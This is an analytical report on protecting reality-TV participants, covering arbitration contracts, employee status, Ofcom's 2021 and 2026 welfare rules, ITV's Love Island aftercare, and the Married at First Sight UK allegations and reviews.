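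Producers can gain more from deciding where a dispute is heard than from a promise not to sue. In the American series *Love Is Blind*, people date through a wall and may get engaged before they see each other. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to organise, quotes the show's contracts in its complaint, *Order Consolidating Cases, Consolidated Complaint and Notice of Hearing*. Participants promised not to sue over a range of claims and agreed to take remaining disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a jury. The arbitrator could not award punitive damages, and the proceedings had to stay confidential. Even if the promise not to sue is invalid, the arbitration clause can keep a claim in private proceedings, where it sets no precedent and future participants cannot learn of it.

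*One season of Love Is Blind resulted in two lawsuits* (Soen, 2026) reports Renee Poche's allegations that the production took her phone, passport and driving licence, and locked her in a hotel room that she could not leave without a chaperone. After she spoke publicly about the show, the production company Delirium began an arbitration against her for $4 million, about 500 times the roughly $8,000 she had earned. She sued in January 2024, but a judge refused to halt the arbitration and sent her own dispute to arbitration as well. Delirium's lawyers said that the company had repeatedly warned her about breaking the agreement, and that she had filed a "headline-grabbing complaint" instead of defending herself in arbitration.

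### Participants as employees

Participants can also seek protection as employees, because the law already recognises that employers owe their staff a duty of care. To decide whether someone is an employee, courts usually look at how the work was done, and especially at who controlled it, so participants resemble staff more closely when a producer controls them more thoroughly. If courts relied on the contract's label instead, most *Love Is Blind* participants would lose, since they agreed that their appearance "is not employment".

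In 2019 the Workers Compensation Commission in New South Wales found that Nicole Prince, a contestant on the Australian renovation programme *House Rules*, was an employee for the purposes of workers' compensation. She had claimed for psychological injury, which she blamed on bullying during filming and on her portrayal as a villain. Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for treatment and lost earnings. An injured worker must link the injury to the job but need not prove that the employer was careless.

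The Australian Lawyers Alliance article builds on this decision to argue that producers owe participants a non-delegable duty. An employer with such a duty remains responsible for safety even if it hires a contractor to handle it, so a producer could not defend itself merely by showing that it had hired a reputable psychologist. The argument is sound for participants who are employees. But the article goes too far in finding "no doubt" that *Married at First Sight* participants could qualify as employees, because one compensation decision about another programme does not settle their status.

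France's highest civil court went further in June 2009, in a case about *L'Île de la tentation*, the French *Temptation Island*. It held that participants were working, and rejected the producer's argument that they were simply being filmed as they lived. They had to join in set activities and show the reactions expected of them, in a place unconnected with their ordinary lives. The production fixed when they woke and slept, had them repeat some scenes, stopped them from leaving or contacting anyone outside, and could send them home for breaking the rules. French employees are entitled to a minimum wage, limits on hours, daily and weekly rest, and protection from unfair dismissal, and their employers must protect their physical and mental health.

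The American complaint over *Love Is Blind* could produce a comparable result, but its prospects are poor. The labour board issued it in December 2024, after Poche and another participant, Nick Thompson, filed charges. It alleges that the producers intentionally misclassified the cast. The contracts it quotes gave the producers extensive control. Participants had to follow all directions and accept recording up to 24 hours a day. Anyone who left without a reason the producers accepted owed them $50,000, more than six times the maximum pay. An engaged participant could refuse to marry, but not turning up at the altar counted as leaving.

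The complaint is an accusation by the board's prosecutors that a judge has yet to test, and the producers have filed answers to it. As of April 2025, the NLRB's docket, *Delirium TV, LLC and Kinetic Content, LLC, Single and/or Joint Employers*, listed Poche's case as open and recorded a February order to reschedule the hearing. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the agency later pulled back from several of its previous leadership's prominent cases. There was no sign of a ruling on the *Love Is Blind* cast by late 2026. Michigan Public (2024) explains that a ruling in the cast's favour would let them discuss their conditions, join a union, and bargain over minimum pay and capped hours. The ruling itself would not set pay or hours.

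Wage law would affect hours more directly. Jeremy Hartwell, another participant, brought a class action in July 2022 alleging that the cast worked up to 20 hours a day, seven days a week, for $1,000 a week, or $7.14 an hour. He also alleged that they waited hours for food and water and were encouraged to drink alcohol on empty stomachs. Soen (2026), in *Love Is Blind cast and crew members sued the show*, writes that the cast and crew "won" $1.4 million, but the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi describes the outcome as a settlement. The production company denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the cast were employees. The case covered more than 100 people, so the average was under $14,000 each before legal fees.

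Overtime pay would make long days expensive. The participant agreement quoted by Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) allows up to 60 hours of production activities a week. At the $15 minimum wage cited in Hartwell's lawsuit, with time and a half after 40 hours, a 60-hour week would cost $1,050, barely more than the participants received. The 140-hour week he alleged would cost at least $2,850. Employees in California are also generally entitled to meal and rest breaks, and safety inspectors can act on workplace hazards before anyone is hurt.

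Employee status has a drawback for people with strong negligence claims. In most American states, an employee injured at work receives workers' compensation but generally cannot sue the employer for negligence, and many states restrict compensation for purely psychological injuries. If Jennifer Strange had been KDND's employee, her family would probably have received far less than $16.6 million.

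## What do broadcasting rules and aftercare schemes require?

A broadcasting regulator can set standards before filming starts, whereas courts compensate a few badly hurt participants afterwards. It can also hear from people whose distress would not count as an injury in law. In Britain the regulator is Ofcom, whose Broadcasting Code required due care only for under-eighteens until 2021.

### How a broad proposal became a narrow one

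By 2019, many viewers were complaining about how programmes treated people. Ofcom's first consultation, published that July, reported 25,322 complaints about *Celebrity Big Brother* in the summer of 2018, when one housemate accused another of assaulting her. Another 2,644 complaints followed an episode of *Love Island* in which Dani Dyer saw a video of her boyfriend reacting to his former partner's arrival. Health professionals who advised productions also warned that care varied across the industry. Ofcom was already reviewing its rules when ITV cancelled *The Jeremy Kyle Show*.

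Ofcom proposed two rules that would require broadcasters to take due care over participants' "welfare, wellbeing and dignity" and to avoid causing them "unjustified distress or anxiety". The rules covered any adult, except presenters and reporters, who agreed to appear in a programme other than a drama, whether for eight weeks on a reality show or two minutes on a radio phone-in.

Ofcom's proposed rule on distress would have directly challenged constructed reality shows. A producer who seats two quarrelling couples together wants them to be upset, and the broadcaster would have had to justify upsetting them. Ofcom had adapted the rule from one that protects children, and in the end it kept the rule only for children. Broadcasters may still distress adults for entertainment, provided they take due care over any risk of significant harm.

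Most of the 30 written responses supported some protection, but Ofcom reported three main objections in its second consultation, in March 2020. The first was that adults do not need the same protection as children, and the second was that the drafting was too wide, especially for news. The third was that the rules were in the wrong part of the Code, because Section Two deals with harm and offence, while Section Seven, on fairness, already gave participants a way to complain about their treatment.

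Ofcom agreed to use Section Seven. This made sense for participants, but it meant that Practices replaced the Rules proposed in 2019. Breaking a Rule breaches the Code, and Practices are weaker.

Ofcom narrowed the text again after the second consultation. Eleven of the 15 responses came from broadcasters, production companies or their trade body, and one came from solicitors for Steve Dymond's family. Channel 4 objected that a duty towards anyone "at risk of harm" would cover everybody, and wanted "significant risk of serious harm" instead. Ofcom settled on "risk of significant harm". It had also planned to make broadcasters warn participants of "negative consequences". Channel 4 pointed out that these might include being mocked for a silly answer on a quiz show, and Ofcom changed the wording to "potential risks".

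News organisations asked for a complete exemption. Ofcom replied that the law on fairness covers every kind of programme. But Ofcom exempted trivial subjects and minor appearances from the new duty, and allowed broadcasters to skip the risk assessment when the public interest justifies it. It also moved the detailed steps for assessing risk from the Code to guidance, as ITV had suggested.

Newsrooms had a strong case for flexible wording, since a reporter with an hour to file cannot send an eyewitness to a psychologist. But Ofcom had decided not to set the level of care by genre, so the same wording applies to a production company with six months to plan a reality show.

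The new provisions apply to programmes that began production on or after 5 April 2021. In *New protections for people taking part in TV and radio shows*, Ofcom's director of standards presented them as a balance between participants' welfare and broadcasters' creative freedom. The large broadcasters did not expect much disruption. The BBC's director of editorial policy told RTS that the corporation's guidance on the subject went back a decade. The provisions mostly formalised what companies like these said they already did, so they probably affected less careful companies more.

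### Due care, informed consent and offence

Practice 7.15, the due care provision, tells broadcasters to carry out a risk assessment to identify any risk of significant harm to a participant.

In her letter to MPs of 29 May 2026, Nicolotti Squires listed the six reasons the Code gives for thinking that someone might be at such risk. The person may be vulnerable, or may not be used to being in the public eye. The programme may film them in an artificial or constructed environment, or be likely to attract a lot of press or social media interest. Its key elements may include potential confrontation, conflict or emotionally challenging situations, or it may require them to deal with sensitive, life-changing or private parts of their life.

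Ofcom's list of six reasons is not exhaustive, and a single reason may be enough. Five of the six would apply to a healthy, confident woman making her first television appearance on *Married at First Sight*. A producer therefore cannot avoid the duty by casting only robust people, because most of the risk Ofcom describes comes from the programme.

Even before 2021, Practice 7.3, on informed consent, said that broadcasters should normally tell participants what a programme is about, what they will be asked to do, what their contractual rights are, and whether the programme has changed in ways that might affect their consent. Since 2021, broadcasters should also explain any risks to participants' welfare that they can reasonably anticipate, and how they will reduce them. Channel 4 repeats this in its own rules for programme makers.

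Practice 7.3 allows broadcasters to withhold information when the public interest justifies it, which helps investigative reporters but is of little use to dating shows. A dating show can still keep its surprises under the 2021 addition, because a producer can warn a contestant about a kind of risk without revealing the particular event. Under Ofcom's guidance, the warning should come as early as possible, in terms the participant can understand, and she may need another if the risks change significantly.

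The third change protects viewers. Rule 2.3 requires broadcasters to justify offensive material by its context, and Ofcom's *Updates to the Broadcasting Code* explains that this material now expressly includes the treatment of people who appear to be at risk of significant harm. Because the rule covers how people appear, a broadcaster might avoid a breach by adding a reassuring scene, whatever happened during filming.

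Ofcom had applied Rule 2.3, which protects the audience, in this way before. It had found *The Jeremy Kyle Show* in breach because of how the programme's treatment of people affected viewers, although according to ITV, Ofcom never upheld a complaint from a guest. *Regulating for care* (*Media, Culture & Society*, 2026), whose subtitle ends with "protection for whom?", analyses the rhetoric behind the 2021 changes.

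### One dating show at three levels of risk

Producers can use Ofcom's sample risk matrix to decide how much care they owe participants. Suppose a company is developing *Second Helpings*, a show in which single people cook for one another. It is considering three versions and wants to cast a nurse who has never been on television.

| Risk | An evening at home | A weekend in a hotel | A month in a farmhouse |
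|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Low: the crew follows a date the couple arranged | Medium: producers choose the couples and direct some conversations | High: producers control the setting and nearly everything people do |
| Format | Low: no emotional challenges | Medium: some awkward questions, which are not central | High: a weekly lie-detector test about the other contestants |
| Profile | Low: little press interest | Medium: some interest | High: nightly episodes and constant comment online |
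| Location and duration | Low: filming close to home | Medium: away from home, but with phones | High: a remote place, with no contact with family |
| Residence | Low: everyone sleeps at home | Medium: a few people share rooms | High: everyone shares a dormitory |
| Participants | Medium: the nurse is new to publicity but well | Medium: she had depression years ago and is now well | High: she is having treatment for depression |

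Even the evening at home isn't low risk in every category, because the matrix gives its lowest rating for participants only to people who are used to publicity or already have someone to advise and represent them. That excludes most of the public. The guidance has no formula for combining the six ratings, so the company has to use its judgement.

For a low-risk programme, Ofcom suggests five steps to consider. The company would tell the nurse about any risks, watch for signs of stress during filming, give her a contact, tell her the broadcast details, and consider whether she needs further support or advice on hostile comments.

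The medium-risk list has 11 steps. Before the weekend in the hotel, the company would consider checking her medical history, assessing her vulnerabilities and consulting an expert. It would also decide how much psychological support to provide during filming, and whether to contact her just before and after the broadcast.

The farmhouse calls for 18. An independent psychologist might assess the nurse before the company selects her, and she would have time to think about taking part and talk to her family. During filming, a psychologist would be available to both cast and crew, dedicated staff would look after welfare, and the company would remove her if it had serious concerns. Afterwards, it might offer counselling, explain how the edit portrays her, and help her deal with the press.

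Most of the 18 steps are questions, such as whether psychological advice should be accessible at all times. A company could answer no to many of them and still follow the guidance, though it would need good reasons if the nurse later complained. No step involves making the format milder. The matrix identifies the lie detector as a high risk and then recommends more care for the person taking the test, although the company could drop the test instead.

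### Aftercare on *Love Island*

Ofcom suggests that producers stay responsive to participants for "an appropriate period of time" after broadcast, and lets producers decide how long that is. ITV's published protocols for *Love Island* are much more specific. ITV introduced most of them in 2019, after the medical review it had commissioned and before Practice 7.15, and added to them over the next few years.

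The scheme starts with screening. An independent doctor and a psychological consultant assess each candidate, and the candidate's own GP reports on their medical history. That report is a useful check because an applicant who badly wants a place has a reason to leave things out. Producers explain the good and bad consequences of taking part, both in person and in writing, and expect candidates to discuss the decision with the people closest to them.

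Contestants then receive training, which includes a video of former contestants describing being filmed around the clock, coping with online abuse and adjusting to life afterwards. ITV chooses which former contestants appear, but the Flemish participants had no such warning. Other sessions cover social media and managing money. ITV added training on inclusive language in 2022 and on respectful behaviour in relationships in 2023, so part of the scheme is now meant to prevent contestants from harming one another.

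A welfare team looks after contestants in the villa and after they leave. ITV offers each of them at least eight therapy sessions back home, along with advice on finding an agent, and keeps in touch for 14 months. It contacts them without waiting for a request, which matters because someone who is ashamed or depressed may not ask for help. The contact also continues past the end of the next summer's series, by which time a new cast has the public's attention.

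Any fixed period of aftercare will be too short for some people. The two former contestants whose deaths helped prompt the parliamentary inquiry both died more than 14 months after leaving the villa. ITV says it will provide further help where necessary, but after the routine calls end, someone has to notice that a former contestant needs it.

Since the winter series of 2023, ITV has also asked contestants to leave their social media accounts dormant while they are in the villa. Friends and relatives used to run the accounts to build up a following, and were often the first to read the abuse. Leaving the accounts dormant spares them both tasks, but it can't stop strangers from posting about contestants elsewhere, and contestants will find those posts when they get their phones back.

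A contestant may also need help with a problem that the producers caused. Ofcom's guidance suggests that participants should sometimes be able to contact a specialist without asking the production team. Otherwise a woman who feels bullied by a producer may have to explain to his colleague why she wants to see the psychologist.

### Complaining to Ofcom

Suppose the nurse spends a miserable month in the farmhouse and believes that the company neglected her. She has to complain herself or authorise someone to do it for her, because a worried viewer can complain only about the effect on the audience. Ofcom normally expects a fairness complaint within 20 working days of broadcast, which suits people who object to how they were edited better than people who become ill months later.

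Ofcom then decides whether it can consider the complaint. Nicolotti Squires explains that by law Ofcom must refuse if the matter is already the subject of legal proceedings, if the complaint is frivolous, or if considering it would be inappropriate for any other reason. It must also refuse if the nurse could go to court instead and Ofcom thinks it inappropriate to intervene. She may therefore have to choose between suing and complaining. The more serious her treatment was, the more likely she is to have a legal remedy, which could count against her at Ofcom.

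Researchers at Aston University found Ofcom had told some participants that their complaints were "not entertained". Nicolotti Squires would not discuss individual cases, which Ofcom keeps confidential. She said Ofcom sometimes refers people to the police or the data protection regulator, and occasionally suggests they seek legal advice.

If Ofcom takes the case, it acts as a judge between the nurse and the broadcaster and gives them equal standing, but the broadcaster is likely to have more evidence. Ofcom advises producers to keep notes of the support they offer, partly so that they can prove it later, while the nurse had no phone for a month and probably kept no records.

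She also has to show that the programme was unfair to her. Even if the company plainly failed to take due care, failing to follow a Practice breaches the Code only if it results in unfairness. Suppose there was no psychologist and she cried every night, but the edit portrayed her accurately and rather kindly. Her best argument would be Ofcom's 2020 statement that due care is part of fair treatment, which suggests that neglecting her was unfair in itself. The broadcaster would reply that Nicolotti Squires's letter separates the failure from the resulting unfairness, and that nothing in the programme was unfair. The broadcaster's reading fits the words of the Code better, but under it Practice 7.15 would have little effect in the cases it seems meant for.

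Ofcom can impose sanctions when a breach is serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless. It can order the broadcaster not to repeat the programme, make it broadcast a summary of the findings, or fine it. The nurse would receive none of the fine. The sanctions apply to the broadcaster, not the company that ran the farmhouse, so they affect the company only through its contract or its chances of another commission.

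This system depends heavily on participants coming forward. When MPs asked in May 2026 why Ofcom had not started its own investigation into *Married at First Sight UK*, Nicolotti Squires said it would investigate as a priority if an individual complained and an investigation was appropriate. Ofcom opened an investigation that July after a fairness and privacy complaint, according to kmfm's *TV watchdog opens investigation into Married At First Sight UK*.

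### The 2026 guidance on intimacy

Dawes (2026), Ofcom's chief executive, had told the same MPs that reality television can involve "particularly high risks". But the 2021 matrix had no row for intimacy. It covered shared accommodation, but not whether contestants were expected to share a bed as part of the format.

Ofcom filled this gap with strengthened guidance on 10 November 2026, drawing on an external review of welfare on *Married at First Sight UK*. Its central principle is that the more a format expects participants to engage in physical or emotional intimacy, "the greater the potential risk of harm" (Mensah, 2026, *Ofcom announces strengthened guidance around constructed reality series following MAFS UK axe*; see also Wetherill, 2026, *Ofcom tightens reality TV welfare guidelines after MAFS UK axe*). Broadcasters should consider stronger protection in these cases, and should protect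 participants from foreseeable risks that broadcasters can control.

The principle rightly focuses on the expectations a format creates, because a couple can feel obliged to touch without anyone ordering them to. Those expectations were also Coleman's concern about *Married at First Sight*.

Ofcom now wants risk assessments to reflect the realities of the format. If a programme has two strangers share a bedroom, a realistic assessment would cover the fact that they will be alone there, that one may feel obliged to have sex, and that one may behave abusively. Listing only "emotional strain" would be inadequate. The company could then plan for each risk, for example by giving each person their own room unless both separately ask to share.

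Broadcasters also need clear procedures for reporting and escalating concerns. If a junior crew member hears a participant say that she is afraid of her on-screen husband, the crew member needs to know whom to tell that day, and that person needs the authority to separate the couple and stop filming. Without such a procedure, the remark may reach only a producer who is behind schedule and thinks it would make a good scene.

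Finally, the guidance calls for ongoing consent during production. For example, a woman who agreed to live with a stranger has not agreed to keep living with him after he frightens her. Practice 7.3 already covered significant changes to the programme, and the 2021 guidance mentioned changing risks. The new guidance makes it clearer that broadcasters should ask participants for consent again, not merely keep them informed.

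The advice is sensible, but it is still guidance. Ofcom still does not approve or ban formats, and participants whose producers ignore the new section must use the same complaints process as before.

### The American comparison

The United States has no equivalent of Practice 7.15. The FCC licenses radio and television stations, but federal law forbids it to censor them, and it sets no standard of care for adult participants. Cable channels and streaming services, which show much of America's reality television, don't need a broadcasting licence. American producers may run welfare schemes as thorough as ITV's, but badly treated participants have to rely on their contracts, the courts and employment law.

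The closest federal rule requires a station that runs a contest to disclose the important terms and conduct the contest substantially as announced. The rule protects people from being cheated and only incidentally from harm. KDND arguably broke it by switching to larger bottles halfway through its water-drinking contest. If the station had announced the larger bottles at the start and used them throughout, it would have complied, but the contest would have been at least as dangerous. The FCC can also refuse to renew a station's licence on broader public interest grounds, but it did not send KDND's renewal to a hearing until 2016, nine years after Jennifer Strange died.

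## Have the reforms protected participants?

The reforms have given many British participants more support than they would once have had, but people still report serious harm, and nobody has established whether it has become rarer. *Married at First Sight UK* is the most demanding test of the reforms. The format expected strangers to live as couples for weeks, and Channel 4 ran an unusually elaborate welfare operation to support them, so if good procedures can make such a format safe, they should have done so here.

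### The allegations

In May 2026 the BBC investigative programme *Panorama* broadcast allegations by three women who had taken part. C21Media's *MPs voice serious concerns over reality TV contributor welfare* reports that two said their on-screen partners had raped them while they were on the show, and the third alleged sexual assault and coercive and controlling behaviour. The men deny the allegations.

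Channel 4 replied that it had acted promptly and appropriately when people raised concerns, given what it knew at the time. It cited background checks, a code of conduct and daily check-ins with a specialist welfare team. In *Letter from Priya Dogra, Chief Executive of Channel 4*, Dogra (2026) told MPs that participants could also reach welfare staff at any hour and get independent psychological support. The team stayed in touch with participants for six months after broadcast, less than half as long as ITV does for *Love Island*.

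Dogra also acknowledged that Channel 4 had known some of the relevant information before it broadcast the series. She defended the decision to broadcast as careful, but withheld the details until the reviews had finished. How bad the decision was depends on what the broadcaster had heard. Showing a marriage that a woman had only described to staff as unhappy was ordinary reality television, but if she had reported an assault, Channel 4 was presenting the relationship as entertainment despite her report.

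The BBC reported that Channel 4 had called the allegations "wholly uncorroborated and disputed". Dogra said that the phrase came from legal correspondence and that the BBC had taken it out of context. In any case, lack of corroboration is weak evidence against an allegation about private events, which seldom have witnesses.

### What the two reviews found

Dogra had commissioned an external review in April, after *Panorama* presented her with the allegations. The law firm Clyde & Co examined how Channel 4 and the production company, CPL, had behaved. Lorraine Heggessey, a former controller of BBC One, considered what should change. Neither tried to decide whether the allegations were true.

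Channel 4 published a summary in November. Clyde & Co had reviewed 31,172 documents and 20 hours of footage, some of it never broadcast, and interviewed participants and people from both companies. The firm concluded that the welfare protocols complied with the Broadcasting Code, and it made no finding that the companies had breached the Code in handling the issues raised with them. But it found isolated incidents in which the companies had not fully implemented the protocols, and it thought they could have reviewed welfare in a more structured way over several series.

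Clyde & Co's review is legally privileged and confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the isolated incidents were. A missed check-in, for example, could be far more serious on the morning after an assault than on a quiet day.

The number of documents offers limited reassurance, because a production's records mostly contain what staff did and what people told them. Suppose a woman is afraid of her on-screen husband and, because he is in the next room, says at her daily check-in that everything is fine. Staff will log that the check-in took place and that she was fine, and a reviewer who reads the log two years later will see a protocol that seems to have worked. Interviews can correct such a record, but Channel 4 has not said how many participants Clyde & Co interviewed.

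Heggessey called the protocols extensive and extremely thorough, and found that other productions had learned from them. She thought it would be reasonable to make more series, provided the producers strengthened the protocols and adjusted the format. Channel 4 says she interviewed people involved in production, welfare, commissioning and compliance. It does not mention interviews with participants, who would know best whether the protocols had worked for them. Still, her view that the format needed adjusting goes further than Ofcom's 2021 guidance, which recommends more care for riskier formats but does not suggest making them milder.

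Ofcom can disagree with a broadcaster's lawyers about whether the broadcaster followed the Code. In its *Letter to C4 Corporation on its Statement of Media Content Policy 2025*, Ofcom said it would examine both reviews and any other evidence before deciding on further action. On 10 November, Mensah mentioned Ofcom's July investigation but gave no outcome. If Ofcom finds a breach, it will contradict at least part of Clyde & Co's conclusions.

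### Why Channel 4 ended the show

Heggessey had said the show could continue, but Dogra thought adopting all the recommendations would fundamentally change it. The format depends on relationships that develop on and off camera over several weeks, and the recommendations called for much more intervention, monitoring and supervision.

A couple who are getting to know each other need time alone, when a welfare team can't see what is happening. A chaperone in the apartment would make the participants safer but would also make the arrangement less like a marriage. The producers could have given up some of the intimacy and kept the matchmaking and the dinner parties, but Dogra evidently doubted the result would be worth making.

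The show was also easier to give up because of its age and the scandal, so her decision does not prove that the format was incompatible with safety. Channel 4 stressed that the reviews had not found the format inherently unsafe.

A series already in production will never be broadcast because CPL did not make it under the strengthened protocols. The decision is striking because both reviewers had largely approved the existing welfare scheme. It protects the cast from publicity but does not undo any harm done during filming. It may also leave them unable to complain to Ofcom, whose fairness rules do not cover programmes that never air.

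### What ReCARETV found

The broadest evidence of how the reforms have worked across programmes comes from ReCARETV, a research project led by Helen Wood, a professor of media at Aston University. Her team conducted 119 interviews over three years about care in unscripted television. Wood gave MPs the results in April, a month before the *Panorama* broadcast, in *Letter from Professor Helen Wood* (2026).

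Wood and her colleagues found considerable evidence of good practice but called the picture "mixed". Half of the people in their sample who had taken part since the 2021 changes reported negative experiences. A third described experiences that "might be considered to include serious harm", including suicidal thoughts, post-traumatic stress, racism and allegations of sexual assault.

The most serious reports came from formats built on conflict and strong emotion, where participants were cut off from friends and family and had the least control. Ofcom's risk matrix would rate such formats as highest risk for much the same reasons. The regulator therefore seems to have identified the right dangers in 2021, but that was not enough to prevent the harm.

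These figures do not show that reality television seriously harms a third of its participants. Not all of the 119 interviews were with participants, since the team had told The Psychologist that it would also interview policy makers, broadcasters, crew and psychologists. The figures for participants come from interviews and a questionnaire. People chose whether to respond, and those who had a terrible time may have been more likely to do so than those who enjoyed themselves.

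The size of this effect depends on how much more likely harmed participants are to come forward than the others. If they are *r* times as likely, and a third of those who come forward were harmed, then the proportion of all participants who were harmed is 1/(1 + 2*r*).

| How likely harmed participants are to come forward, compared with others | True proportion harmed |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 1 in 2 |
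| Equally likely | 1 in 3 |
| Five times as likely | 1 in 11 |
| Twenty times as likely | 1 in 41 |

The top row could be right. Wood's team found that confidentiality clauses deter people from describing what happened to them, and some people avoid talking about a trauma for years. The lower rows seem more likely to critics of media researchers than to anyone who has signed a contract with such a clause, but nobody knows which row is right.

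A self-selected sample can show that something happens much more reliably than it can show how often. If even a few of these accounts are accurate, participants have suffered serious harm since the reforms, however unrepresentative the sample is. The pattern across formats is also useful, although it could be distorted if people from the most notorious programmes were the most eager to respond.

To find out whether the reforms reduced harm, researchers would need to compare participants from before and after 2021. That comparison would be imperfect, because earlier participants would have had longer to recover or to develop problems, and the mix of programmes would have changed. The best design would follow whole casts from the day they signed, including people who had no complaints.

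ReCARETV and *Panorama* also shouldn't be counted as two independent sources. The MPs who wrote to Ofcom described the documentary as based on the researchers' work, so both may draw on some of the same experiences.

### Complaints

Many participants told the ReCARETV team that they had not known they could complain to Ofcom. Others had complained to the production company, then the broadcaster and finally Ofcom, which would not "entertain" the complaint. Wood and her colleagues warn that this can traumatise people again. Someone who has described an assault to three organisations may reasonably take Ofcom's reply to mean that nobody believes her, although Ofcom may have refused for a legal reason unrelated to whether she is telling the truth.

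Nicolotti Squires told MPs that Ofcom publicises its protections before popular reality shows air and explains its procedures on its website. This information probably reaches viewers more reliably than it reaches contestants who have already handed in their phones. Productions could give participants a page about Ofcom when they sign their contracts and again after broadcast, when the time limit for complaints starts.

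Ofcom's confidentiality about individual cases is sensible, but Wood's team also criticised Ofcom for not publishing statistics on the complaints it does not entertain. An annual total, with the reasons for refusal, would not identify anyone. Without that figure, a low number of breaches could mean that productions are careful or that few complaints get through.

Viewers had complained about *Married at First Sight UK* since its first series in 2015, sometimes about harmful behaviour they had seen on screen. Nicolotti Squires wrote that none of these complaints had raised an issue that Ofcom thought warranted investigation. Viewers see only what the editors leave in, so they are poorly placed to detect abuse that happens off camera.

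As of 29 May, Ofcom had not seen the ReCARETV data and had written to the researchers for more detail. Five years after changing the Code, it was still relying largely on individual complaints and outside researchers to learn how the change was working.

### Do welfare procedures keep risky formats going?

Emily Coleman argues that welfare measures may help risky formats survive. A nervous applicant may sign because a psychologist will be available, and a commissioner who might have rejected the format may approve it after seeing a long protocol. This argument is more troubling than the complaint that some productions neglect welfare measures, because it applies even to careful productions.

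Coleman's *The People We Watch* gives evidence of how such procedures work in practice, based on interviews with documentary participants and a smaller number of the people who filmed them. Participants usually described psychological screening as a phone questionnaire, which anyone who badly wanted a place could answer dishonestly. Many who were entitled to aftercare did not use it. One stopped after a single session because she felt judged, and another distrusted the psychologist because "she works for the BBC".

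Coleman also cites Dart Centre research on distress among people working in factual television. It found cases in which producers had used psychological tests meant to protect participants to pick the people most likely to generate drama, including some whom the psychologists had advised them to avoid.

Liane Piper's experience shows how care and filming can conflict. She has body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with imagined defects in one's appearance, and received therapy while taking part in a BBC documentary, *Ugly Me*. The crew filmed nearly all of her 20 sessions. They also pressed her to go swimming, one of her greatest fears, and told her it was "good therapy". She panicked in the pool and they had to stop. Piper found the crew empathetic but felt that the constant challenges had made her condition worse. More counselling afterwards would not have addressed this,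 because the filming was undermining the therapy she was already receiving.

These interviews are a limited test of the reforms. *Ugly Me* dates from 2018, before the new rules, although some of Coleman's other interviewees were among the first to receive the new kind of support. She recruited some people through her own contacts and preferred those with a lot at stake. She also chose only people filmed in their real lives, which excluded shows like *Married at First Sight* that place participants in wholly artificial situations.

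A good reply to Coleman can draw partly on her own interviews. Most of her participants valued the experience and would do it again. Vicki Beckett, who took part in a documentary about stillbirth, said the producers' regular calls had helped her cope. Another participant, Jo Lockwood, had little faith in the psychologists but would spend an hour on the phone to a producer after an argument with her wife. The psychologist John Oates, writing for the Open University, describes ten years with the BBC series *Child of Our Time*, whose team followed a care protocol before, during and after each series and made sure families were happy with how they were portrayed.

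Risky formats also flourished before the reforms. *The Jeremy Kyle Show* ran for 14 years without the legitimacy that Practice 7.15 might have given it. A welfare review helped to end *Married at First Sight UK*, but for years before that, the programme's welfare protocols may have made it easier to defend. Channel 4 put them near the top of its statement when the allegations emerged.

Coleman's inference remains untested. A researcher could test it by asking commissioners which formats they had rejected on welfare grounds and whether a stronger protocol had changed their minds. Coleman is more convincing when she objects that the industry concentrates on repairing harm that filming has already caused. For example, a production can offer a participant eight sessions of therapy without considering whether it could drop the scene that made her need them.

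### Crews who are too tired to help

A welfare protocol depends on people who notice trouble and are willing to act. In 2021, researchers at Bournemouth University surveyed 1,184 people working in British unscripted television for a project sponsored by the broadcasting union Bectu. Bectu's *New report details the need for new management practices in Unscripted TV* (2021) describes persistent poor management and difficulty keeping skilled workers. Only 41% of respondents thought teams were well managed most of the time. Of those who managed others, 70% had no management training.

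Bournemouth University's *State of Play* links these practices to damage to workers' mental health. Unhappy workers had more reason to fill in the survey, a weakness it shares with ReCARETV's sample. The pandemic had also made that year especially bad, and the survey did not measure what happened to participants.

The headteacher in *Educating the East End*, a 2014 Channel 4 series about a school, told Coleman that the team filmed it in about half the time taken for earlier series. The crew slept for about three hours a night and interviewed people at eight or nine in the evening. A producer that tired may not notice that a teacher, who is also tired, has gone quiet.

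Insecure work can also discourage people from speaking up. Most crew are freelancers who need the next job. If a welfare producer thinks a participant should go home, she may have to say so to the person who decides whether to hire her again. In *Former welfare producer reveals hidden costs of safeguarding reality TV participants*, Pringle describes leaving welfare work after 15 years in television, on shows that included *Married at First Sight UK*. She writes of freelancers with limited resources and little job security who have to protect vulnerable people. ReCARETV also heard from crew members who felt pressured to take part in morally compromising situations.

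The people who know participants best often have little power. Coleman found that executives who have never met a participant routinely have the final say over how a programme portrays her. A junior producer may promise in good faith that a painful conversation will stay out of the programme, and then be overruled during editing.

Hiring specialists helps only if they are competent and others listen to them. Coleman (2024) reports in *Strictly scandal* that welfare producers and media psychologists have no agreed accreditation standards. Fiona Fletcher, who founded the Film and TV Welfare Association, told her that without a trained person in charge of welfare, psychological reports will often "sit in a folder". The production can then show a regulator a report that has not made the participant any safer.

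### Can a production comply and still cause foreseeable harm?

Wood and her colleagues asked MPs whether serious harm that people had foreseen could still occur on a production that complied with the Code. In principle it can, because the Code requires due care but does not guarantee a result. Similarly, a patient's death under a careful surgeon does not by itself show that surgical standards are too low.

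*Married at First Sight UK* doesn't settle whether this has happened. If the women's accounts are true and Clyde & Co was right about compliance, the show is a clear example. If the accounts are true but Ofcom finds a breach, the fault may lie more with the companies than with the rules. If the accounts are untrue, the case provides little evidence about whether the rules prevent this kind of harm.

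But whatever happened to the three women, Channel 4's and Ofcom's decisions are good evidence that a production can comply with the rules and still be unsafe. Channel 4 refused to broadcast a finished or half-finished series because its protocols fell short of the new recommendations, although lawyers had found the earlier protocols compliant. Five days after the show was cancelled, Ofcom published its guidance on intimacy, a risk that its 2021 matrix had left out.

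The old rules are hard to defend on the grounds that standards always improve, because anyone could see the risk in having strangers share a bed, and separate bedrooms were already possible. That defense is fair when the danger was unknown or the remedy unavailable. A car that met the safety rules of its day, for example, was not defective just because later cars had airbags.

The remaining difficulty is that protecting participants better would mainly mean changing the format. In the KHJ case, the Californian court held it against the radio station that a safer contest could have entertained its listeners. But even Ofcom's new guidance leaves broadcasters their editorial freedom, so a producer can still hire another welfare officer instead of removing a source of stress such as the shared bed.

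## How do AI systems arrange social situations for people?

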